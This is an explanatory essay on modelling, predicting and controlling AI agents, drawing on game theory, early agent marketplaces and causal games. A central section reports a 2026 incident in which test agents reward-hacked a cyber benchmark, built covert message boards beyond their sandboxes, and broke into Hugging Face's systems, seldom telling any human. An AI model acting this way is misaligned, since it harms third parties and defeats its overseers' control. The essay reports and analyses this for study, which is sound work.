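# Modelling, predicting and controlling AI agents in multi-agent settings: why people need to, and why it is hard

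## Agents, shared settings and the three tasks

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal with some independence from the people who started it. Agents now buy goods, manage calendars and write software, sometimes for days at a time, and they increasingly encounter other agents as they work. Anyone who relies on an agent faces three tasks. Modelling an agent means representing what drives its behaviour, predicting it means saying what will happen, and controlling it means reliably changing what it does. Economists and computer scientists worked on all three long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

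### Two buyers and one mill

Suppose a bakery and a restaurant chain each use a software agent to buy flour from the same mill, which has ten tonnes left this month. Each business is its agent's *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for.

An agent's *policy*, which game theorists call its "strategy", is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into an action. The bakery's agent might offer 400 dollars a tonne, add 10 dollars each day that the mill refuses, and stop at 450. A language-model agent's policy cannot be stated so briefly, because it is determined by billions of learned numbers together with whatever instructions the principal typed.

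*Utility* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. Ten tonnes at 400 dollars might score 10 for the bakery's agent, ten tonnes at 450 might score 7, and no flour might score 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. The agent prefers a guaranteed purchase at 450 to a coin toss between flour at 400 and no flour, because the coin toss scores only 5 on average. The scores may not match what the principal wants. If the bakery rewards its agent only for a low price per tonne, the agent can score well while leaving the bakery without enough flour to bake.

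A setting is *multi-agent* when the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. An offer of 420 dollars from the bakery's agent wins the flour if the chain's agent offers 410 and loses if the chain's agent offers 430, though the bakery's agent is the same in both cases. The mill counts as an agent too, whether a person or a program answers its messages. Almost every real setting is multi-agent by this definition. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) makes the same point, arguing that any environment worth acting in already contains people, institutions or other software with their own objectives.

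Researchers have never fully agreed on what an agent is. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a colleague's remark that the question is embarrassing for their field, just as "what is intelligence?" is for AI as a whole. They settled on four properties: an agent acts without direct intervention, interacts with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They also listed further assumptions that researchers sometimes add, including "benevolence", which means that agents have no conflicting goals and each therefore tries to do what others ask. That assumption does not hold for the two flour buyers.

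### From price rules to language models

The software agents of the 1990s were often simple enough to check by hand. *Kasbah*, a 1996 paper by Chavez and Maes from the MIT Media Lab, described a website where people created agents to buy and sell for them. The agents used no AI techniques. The owner of a selling agent set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose one of three curves for lowering the price from the first to the second. At each turn the agent contacted one potential buyer, offered the item at its current price and, if the buyer refused, recorded the buyer's price. It contacted every potential buyer once before contacting any of them again.

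Their worked example has one agent selling an ace of spades, with a desired price of 100, a lowest price of 50, a straight-line fall and 226 seconds to go. Its asking price after t seconds is therefore

p(t) = 100 − 50 × t / 226

which comes to 75 at the halfway point. The *sale* price is another matter, because it depends on the buyers. One buying agent starts at 70 and climbs towards 110 over 286 seconds. Another starts at 50 and climbs towards 85 over 226 seconds. If each agent accepts any offer at least as good as its own current price, the seller and the keener buyer meet after about 83 seconds, at a price near 82. Take the keener buyer away and the card sells some 50 seconds later for about 71. The seller's policy is the same in both cases, and its owner is 11 worse off because of someone else's absence.

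Language models changed the agents more than the setting. Dignum and Dignum describe older agents as controllable but limited, since engineers had to supply all the intelligence by hand. A language model can produce a decision in any situation, but the decision is occasionally unexpected and harmful. Agents also communicate more freely. Kasbah's agents could ask each other three questions (what is the item, what is the price, do you accept this offer), whereas newer ones negotiate in ordinary prose. Shared protocols still exist, and the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists Agent2Agent, a Linux Foundation project for communication between agents.

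Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees, is a modern counterpart to Kasbah. Anthropic's language model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became instructions for that person's agent. The agents then struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking their principals to approve them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with only one run counting for real, and in two of the runs it assigned some people a weaker model. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did.

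Shared settings are generally less friendly than a group of colleagues swapping ping-pong balls. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take on extended tasks for people among participants whose objectives may coincide, partly overlap or conflict.

### Games and equilibria

Game theory supplies the standard way to write such a setting down. A *game* consists of a set of agents, the policies open to each, and a utility for each agent under every combination of policies. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined both the game and the kind of stable point that now carries his name. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. In symbols, the policies π* form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other policy πᵢ that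 agent i could use,

uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

where uᵢ is agent i's utility and π₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium policies of everyone else. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a version without symbols: if all the players announced their policies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

Driving is the usual example. Two cars approach each other, and each driver chooses to keep to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets a utility of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0.

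| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because a driver who switches sides alone gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1. CORE Econ's *Coordination games and conflicts of interest* points out that people drive on the left in Japan and on the right in the United States.

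Strictly, there is a third equilibrium, since the usual count of two covers only policies that always pick the same side. Nash also allowed policies that choose at random, and showed that with them every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. If each driver tosses a fair coin to pick a side, either side gives the other driver an average of ½, so neither gains by changing policy alone. This is an equilibrium even though the drivers pick mismatched sides half the time.

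The outcome of this game is hard to predict because it has more than one equilibrium. Someone who knows the rules, what both drivers want and that both reason perfectly still cannot say which side they will use without a further fact from outside the table, such as a law or a habit. An equilibrium also does not have to be good for anyone. In a farming example from CORE Econ, two neighbours each earn 6 if they grow the crops that suit their own land and 4 if they grow the crops that suit each other's. Both arrangements are equilibria, so the neighbours can stay stuck in the worse one.

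Real players also may not reach an equilibrium. Holt and Roth report that in some experiments people settle into one quickly, while in others the equilibrium predicts their behaviour poorly however long they play. It is safer to use equilibria to identify which arrangements are stable, and to check separately whether a given set of agents will reach one.

### How the three tasks come apart

A *model* of an agent can take very different forms, such as Kasbah's price formula or a description of the agent's beliefs and goals. One can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and goals. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat the example of a light switch, which one could describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that somebody wants light. This description matches everything the switch does, but it is useless because the wiring explains the same behaviour more briefly.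 For a large program, a complete technical description may exist but be far too long to explain a single action. The best available model can then be "it wants cheap flour and believes the mill is running out".

People can predict an agent's behaviour without a model of this sort. A clerk at the mill who has watched the bakery's agent for a year may forecast Monday's offer very well without knowing what produces it. But the forecasts may fail if the unseen causes of the pattern change. Dignum and Dignum imagine an assistant that books flights to a conference. The first time, it picks a return flight just after the last session. The next time, it picks one on the morning of the final day because that seat is on sale. The traveller could learn little from the first trip about how the assistant weighs price against attendance.

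Owners can control an agent to some extent without predicting what it will do. Kasbah let owners require their agent to get approval before closing a deal, so they could judge the deal when it arrived without having foreseen it. More often, control means changing something in advance and counting on the effect. In *Project Deal*, some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Those sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but the sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who gave the instruction paid no less either. With 69 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. The choice of model, however, had a clear effect. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

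The agents followed their instructions on style. When one employee asked for the manner of a cowboy down on his luck, the agent adopted it fully and wrote wistfully about sunsets. As far as the data show, the instructions did not affect the agents' results, which depended on the other agent they were dealing with.

A good forecast of undisturbed behaviour is also not enough to predict what a change will do. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, separates predictions from *interventions*, deliberate changes made to a system from outside, and treats both in a single framework of causal games. In his example, one producer in a supply chain suffers a disruption, and the effect on the whole system depends on how the other agents adapt and whether they know about the disruption. Similarly, if the bakery in the flour market cuts its agent's ceiling from 450 dollars to 410, the outcome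 depends partly on whether the chain's agent notices and lowers its own offers.

### Exact actions, probabilities and bounds

Predictions also differ in how specific they are. The most specific kind gives the exact action, for example that the Kasbah seller will ask 75 at the halfway point. This requires a deterministic policy and an observer who knows both the policy and all its inputs. Even in Kasbah these conditions did not always hold, because the marketplace shuffled the order in which agents took their turns.

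Predicting a probability for each action is less demanding than predicting the action itself, and sometimes it is the best prediction possible. If a tax inspector chooses whom to audit at random, nobody can reliably predict the next choice. Language-model agents usually have some randomness too, because the software picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can lead to different actions.

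The remaining kind of prediction is a *bound*, a statement of what the agent will never do. For example, the Kasbah seller will never accept less than 50. A bound leaves nearly all of the agent's behaviour unspecified, but it is the prediction many principals need. The bakery may not care whether its agent offers 410 or 430 dollars, so long as it never offers more than 450. A low probability that the agent will do something is not a bound unless that probability is exactly zero. If an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overpaying on each purchase, it has about a 63 per cent chance of overpaying at least once in a thousand purchases.

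Bounds can also hold where exact prediction fails. Nobody can deduce from the driving game which side the cars will use, but "both keep to the same side" is true in both the left-hand and right-hand equilibria. Fox's framework allows questions like this about what holds in every Nash equilibrium of a game. But this bound fails in the coin-tossing equilibrium, where the cars meet head-on half the time, so a bound is reliable only if the list of cases it was checked against is complete.

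What enforces a bound also matters. Kasbah's price floor was part of the program that set the price. A language model can fail to follow a floor that a principal types into its instructions, and Dignum and Dignum noted in 2025 that agents built on language models often cope badly with several numerical limits at once.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Four features of present-day agents make all of this harder than it was for a card-selling program. First, when many agents interact, each one's results depend on all the others. Ko and Jin (2026) argue in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* that agents can have all four of the 1995 properties and still fail to work as a group. Second, over long runs, early actions affect which later ones are possible, so a small forecasting error can grow with every step. Third, self-interested agents adjust to incentives and to one another, and they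 may also adjust to the measures people use to predict or control them. Fourth, everyone's knowledge is uncertain, because agents hold private information and, as Mirsky and colleagues stress, the beliefs, goals and abilities of others are only partly observable.

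## Why people need to model, predict and control agents

These difficulties matter more because people usually cannot watch their agents work and step in when something looks wrong. People hand over a task because they lack the time or skill to do it themselves, and watching the agent closely takes nearly as much of both. The bakery's owner could read every message to the mill before her agent sends it, but she would save little time over writing the messages herself.

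### From delegation to reliance

People who delegate a decision to an agent still bear most of its consequences. If a bakery's buying agent agrees to pay 600 dollars a tonne, the bakery pays the bill, because the agent has no money of its own. People who delegated nothing can also be harmed. For example, a mill might turn away other customers for a buyer whose agent then backs out. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

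The owner therefore has much less say in what the agent does but still bears most of the risk. Delegating on these terms is reasonable only if she has grounds to expect certain behaviour from the agent, which she can get by modelling, predicting and controlling it. A model gives her a reason to expect the behaviour, testing forecasts gives her a record of correct predictions, and control lets her rule out some outcomes.

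Modelling, prediction and control can substitute for one another to some extent. If the agent pays from an account that holds 4,500 dollars, the owner knows the most it can spend without having to model how it bargains. But she still has to predict whether she will have flour on Monday.

This argument depends on mistakes being harmful. Someone who lets an agent sort copies of their holiday photos can look at the result and start again. People need stronger grounds for relying on an agent when it could do more damage or when the damage would be harder to undo.

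### Trusted and trustworthy

People trust an agent when they rely on it without checking. An agent is *trustworthy* if it behaves as the people relying on it have good reason to expect. Trustworthiness depends on the agent and the evidence about it, not on whether anyone trusts it, so people may trust an untrustworthy agent or fail to trust a trustworthy one.

Suppose the bakery's agent has bought flour sensibly for a year in which the mill never ran short, and the owner has stopped reading its reports. That record is no evidence of how the agent behaves in a shortage. She trusts the agent more than she has reason to, and if it handles the first shortage well, she will have been lucky.

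People can also check an agent so much that they lose the benefit of delegating to it. The program behind a Kasbah selling agent prevented it from selling below its price floor. An owner who insisted on approving every deal only because she feared a sale below the floor gained no protection, and she could lose a buyer while she slept.

Trustworthiness is also specific to particular behaviour in particular conditions. The Kasbah seller could be trusted to keep to its price floor, but that was no evidence that the card it was selling was genuine. An agent can be trustworthy without being kind. A ruthless bargainer that reliably stays within its limits is easier to rely on than a well-meaning one whose behaviour nobody can predict.

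### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trusted its AI agents more than it had grounds to. Agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The main accounts, all from 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report, its shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and an outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

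The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks appear to have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

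OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the tests with reduced safeguards. The agents worked without the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous cyber tasks, without the usual standing instructions, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not run its monitors that read an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The main barrier left was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox.

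The agents' organisation began earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note requesting it in an internal store of software packages that other agents could also reach. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store became a message board. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

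Modelling failed at this stage. OpenAI had set up the work as many separate test-takers, and a note addressed to a stranger seems merely odd if the agents are understood that way. Someone who understood them as agents that share what they find would see the note as a warning that all of them might soon know what one had discovered.

On 27 June, staff failed to predict what would follow from a run of AI agents that they could easily have stopped. A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Letting it continue meant predicting that nothing much worse would follow. It is hard to tell from outside why they thought so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report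 contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

### The repair and what followed

On 4 July the agents' traffic took the package store offline. Staff investigated and found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the weakness they had identified, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board that used a different mechanism.

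OpenAI mispredicted the effect of the repair, which changed the agents' surroundings but not their policy. It later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply over a training run that fed into the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or see why it mattered, although other staff had come across it in May and June. Control failed because the leaders had an accurate model of the software flaw but not of why agents kept looking for flaws.

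OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. METR dates the first message on the main new board to the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

They also divided the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger computing budget. The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents adopted names, set up mailboxes, and developed rules for pausing a shared project or vetoing a step. About 700 of them later joined the intrusion into Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. They copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems.

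The agents' reason for breaking in shows why a model of an agent should include its beliefs. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But some had read the paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, and how the scorer worked, would have predicted that they would hand in their flags and stop. Instead they spent days trying to find out how to fool a check that did not exist, and this led to the break-in.

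During the intrusion, OpenAI failed to model, predict or control its agents, and much of the effective control came from the victim, Hugging Face. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

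### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour. The agents engaged in *reward hacking* (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, communicated through unapproved channels, and took on goals from one another. OpenAI also blamed its own decisions, including missing safeguards and a weak response to early signs, and called the incident a "warning shot".

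OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company first saw the matter mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones at odds with what it intended, to solve hard tasks. While a security problem leads people to patch software, misaligned strategies also lead them to ask what the agents will try after the patch.

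METR found that many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

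OpenAI quotes some exceptions, agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. It also describes an agent that hesitated over unauthorised harm to a real company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. This was another case of trust without grounds, this time between two agents, because neither had any authority over Hugging Face's servers.

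OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes the search for ready-made solutions as a primary driver of the attack, while METR concluded that most agents were after information about the scorer. METR had an AI model sort 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. For about 60 it was understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30 it was getting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to study the scorer.

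METR's investigators themselves relied on AI assistants to read most of the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The assistants were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also used by about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One assistant summarised a case in which an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. METR spot-checked what it could but still had to defer substantially to its assistants, and it lists this among the reasons for caution about its findings.

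OpenAI points out that the safeguards it had left off make a large difference. In early experiments after the incident, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous ones. This is good evidence that the July agents behaved far worse than the same models would in an ordinary product for customers.

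A hundredfold reduction in the probability of a harmful act is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the act can still happen. When tens of thousands of agents share a board, a rare act by one of them may be enough to cause harm. For example, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and hundreds of agents could then use them. The 27 June alarm also shows that detection helps only if somebody acts on it.

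There have been other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project during a test.

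### Relying on colleagues, firms and markets

An obvious objection is that people rely on one another all the time without modelling, predicting or controlling each other, so software should not be held to a higher standard. The bakery's owner cannot say what her night manager will do at three in the morning, does not know how the mill's managers make decisions, and buys wheat products at prices set by thousands of strangers. If she had to predict each of their acts first, she would never open the shop.

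Exact prediction is too much to ask, as the objection says. But when the owner relies on people, she also relies on limits on their behaviour, on their reputations and on the law, which she rarely has to think about. Some of these carry over to agents better than others.

Some limits on a night manager are deliberate, such as having a key to the shop but no access to the bank account. Others exist because the manager is human. The manager is one person, gets tired, and cannot recruit several hundred like-minded colleagues overnight. After the incident, OpenAI advised people to stop assuming that the limits of individual people's attention and coordination will constrain a cyberattack. People can also set deliberate limits on agents, and the sandbox was one, but it failed.

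Other people also limit what a person does. A manager who proposed robbing the mill would probably be refused, and somebody might call the police. Agents did sometimes restrain each other. One asked the board for consent to send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, using a machine that agents had broken into. Another vetoed the email as "social engineering", which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent complied. The restraint was real, but it was odd to apply it to a polite email when both agents belonged to a group engaged in hacking. One agent that found evidence of a serious breach wondered whether to notify someone, then noted that there was no user to tell. A clear reporting channel might have helped, though other agents reasoned that reporting was not their task.

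Markets protect people partly through variety. If one mill cheats the bakery, another may not. That protection weakens when the alternatives are copies of each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too. Around 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single model.

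Reputation can restrain an agent only if the agent has a lasting identity and a future worth protecting. The agents in July had little of either. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. One agent agreed to give up its run after reasoning that its own utility might already be "near zero". An agent in that position has no future dealings in which a bad reputation could hurt it.

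Agents also could not always tell who had sent a message. On 13 July one agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only that a message comes from the holder of a certain key, not that the holder should be believed.

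A reputation could attach to the model instead, since thousands of customers use the same one. But if changing the instructions and surrounding software can shift a model's behaviour a hundredfold, a good record in one setup is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. The developer is a better candidate because it can lose customers. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) proposes a credit system for AI, partly because some agents may have no owner. A credit score would need to follow an agent from job to job, and a fall in the score would need to leave the agent worse off. Neither condition held for agents that existed for a few days.

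Legal recourse exists, but it is against people and companies rather than the agents themselves. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to, and relies on the new rule about autonomous AI to block the defence that the agents did it. The suit also asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

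The new rule removes one defence, but the plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. Much may depend on the word "knowingly". OpenAI says its staff did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the plaintiffs argue that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The late-May sightings and the June alarm give that argument some support. Another developer, Anthropic, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

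Courts also need to know whom to blame. In this case the company responsible was large and came forward, but it still took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure for anyone to link the break-in to OpenAI's test. If an agent has no owner, or its owner stays silent, the victim might never find anyone to sue.

Even where the law works well, it cannot deter an AI agent directly. A fine or injunction applies to the agent's principal or developer, who can avoid another only by predicting what their agents will do and being able to stop them.

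## How an agent is modelled and a prediction computed

Forecasting what an agent will do before it has done any harm requires a model. The modeller writes down what each agent can do, what it knows and what it wants, then works out which policies the agents would choose and what would result. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced *causal games*, a kind of model that also covers the effects of changing the situation.

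### A job market as a causal game

Fox explains causal games with a small job market example, adapted from a model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, using an automated system that is given the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. The firm's payoff doesn't depend directly on education, so a degree matters to the firm only as a signal of temperament.

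A causal game is a diagram with three kinds of variable. Nature sets the chance variables (here, the worker's temperament), the agents set the decision variables (whether to study, whether to hire), and the utility variables represent what each agent gets. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means that its value depends on the variable where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent knows the value of that starting variable when it chooses. Arrows therefore run from temperament to studying and from studying to hiring, but not from temperament to hiring, because the firm cannot see temperament.

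The decision variables have no probabilities until the agents choose their policies. With both policies filled in, the game becomes an ordinary probability model. Writing T for temperament, S for studying and H for hiring,

P(T, S, H) = P(T) × π_worker(S | T) × π_firm(H | S)

where each π is a policy. Averages follow directly. If nobody studies and the firm hires everyone, for example, the firm gets ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5 per applicant.

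Hammond and colleagues represent where policies come from by giving every variable a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that sets it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism behind temperament is the fifty-fifty odds. Arrows between mechanisms show what an agent takes into account when it picks a policy. The firm's best policy depends on the worker's policy, the share of hard workers and the firm's own payoffs. Once the firm knows the worker's policy, the worker's payoffs make no further difference to its choice.

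The worker's best policy also depends on the firm's, so the arrows between the two policies form a loop, which standard causal diagrams cannot contain. A loop can have several solutions, and in a game these are the equilibria.

The last component is a *rationality relation*, a rule for which policies an agent might choose given what it is responding to. The usual rule is that each agent picks a best response to the others' policies, which makes the solutions Nash equilibria. A modeller can use a different rule, for example that an agent picks any policy close to the best, or that it acts at random.

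### Same incentives, different predictions

Suppose the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability x. The firm's average payoff is 3x − 2(1 − x) from hiring and −x from rejecting, so it does better by hiring whenever x is above one third. If it knew nothing about an applicant, it would put x at one half and hire them.

In one equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. The worker gets 5, the most anyone can get in this game, and the firm gets 0.5.

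In another, everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. A hard worker gets 4 and a lazy one gets 3, for an average of 3.5. Even lazy workers study, because they would get nothing without a degree. The firm still gets 0.5, since it hires the same mix of people as before. It never meets a non-graduate, so refusing to hire them does not lower its payoff.

As in the driving game, knowing what the agents want is not enough to predict which equilibrium they will reach, but also knowing a fact about their behaviour might be. For example, seeing a single graduate rules out the equilibrium in which no one studies.

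*Subgame perfection*, game theorists' best-known way of discarding implausible equilibria, rules out those that rest on threats an agent would not carry out. It does this by checking every part of a game that could stand alone as a smaller game. The job market has no such part, so it rules out neither equilibrium.

Fox also lists a mixed equilibrium. Lazy workers never study, hard workers study half the time, and the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. A hard worker gets 4 on average either way (5 − 1 with a degree, 0.8 × 5 without), so they have no reason to prefer one choice over the other. Workers overall also get 4 on average.

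A computed prediction is therefore often a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Here the worker's average payoff may be 3.5, 4 or 5, depending on the equilibrium. The firm's is 0.5 in all three, so a forecaster can predict the firm's average payoff without knowing whether anyone will study.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* concerns what we can infer about one fact by observing another, which is what prediction requires. *Intervention* concerns what happens if somebody changes something from outside, which is what control requires. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, and they help explain why an agent's action turned out as it did.

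In the mixed equilibrium, similar questions at the three levels have different answers.

| Level | Question | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A worker chose to study. How well do they do? | 4 |
| Intervention | The government makes a random worker study, and the firm does not know. How well do they do? | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual | A worker chose not to study. How well would they have done with a degree? | 3.33 |

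The firm hires every graduate in this equilibrium, so the answers differ only in the cost of studying. Only hard workers choose to study, and their cost is 1. The average cost for a random worker is 1.5. Two thirds of the people who choose not to study are lazy, so their average cost would be 1.67. (Fox gives 3.5 as the answer to the counterfactual question, but that figure doesn't account for the fact that people who choose not to study are more likely to be lazy.) If a government saw graduates doing well and made everyone study, it would be wrong to expect a payoff of 4 each, because studying costs lazy workers more.

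Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. Suppose a lazy worker skipped university and the firm rejected her. The first step is to infer the hidden facts from what happened, including that the firm's random draw went against her. The second is to change one fact by giving her a degree. The third is to work out the result with everything else as it was. The firm would have hired her, and her payoff would have been 3 instead of 0. The missing degree explains the rejection, although skipping university was still a sensible choice, worth 4 to her on average.

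Each level requires more knowledge than the one before. Predicting associations takes only the right probabilities. Predicting the effects of interventions also takes arrows that represent real causes. Answering counterfactual questions also takes the details of how chance enters, which an agent's policy does not specify. For example, a firm that hires four in five non-graduates might draw a random number for each applicant, or it might reject every fifth one. Both methods give the same hiring rate, but the choice between them could affect whether a rejected applicant would have got the job by applying a day later. Fox deals with this by assuming that an agent's random draws in different situations are independent, which may not be true of a real agent.

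*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) combines causal models with games in another way. It builds the game from a causal model, so that each move by an agent is an intervention on one of the model's variables.

### A ban on studying

Now suppose that everybody studies, the firm hires only graduates, and the government bans studying.

If the firm does not find out before it fixes its hiring policy, it keeps rejecting non-graduates, which now means rejecting everyone. Workers get 0. The firm gets −0.5 on average, because half the people it rejects are hard-working and it gets −1 for each of them.

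If the firm finds out about the ban in time, it realises that it can no longer infer anything about an applicant from the lack of a degree. It hires everyone, so workers get 5 and the firm gets 0.5. The ban therefore raises the average worker's payoff by 1.5 or lowers it by 3.5, depending on whether the firm finds out in time.

Fox calls an intervention *pre-policy* if agents can adapt to it and *post-policy* if they cannot. To predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then solves it. For a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then makes the change while holding the policies fixed. OpenAI's rebuild of its package store in July was a pre-policy intervention, and the agents had a new message board the day after testing resumed.

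The effect also depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. If nobody was studying, the ban changes nothing, whether or not the firm knows about it.

Even knowing the equilibrium may not be enough to predict what a firm would do. Everybody still studies if the firm would hire some non-graduates, as long as it would hire no more than three in five. (At that rate a lazy worker expects 3 without a degree, the same as with one.) Under a secret ban, workers would average 3 at a firm that would hire three in five non-graduates, and 0 at a firm that would hire none. Nobody could have told these two firms apart by watching them before the ban, because neither had ever met a non-graduate. Even years of accurate records could therefore leave a forecaster unable to say what either firm would do on the first day of the ban.

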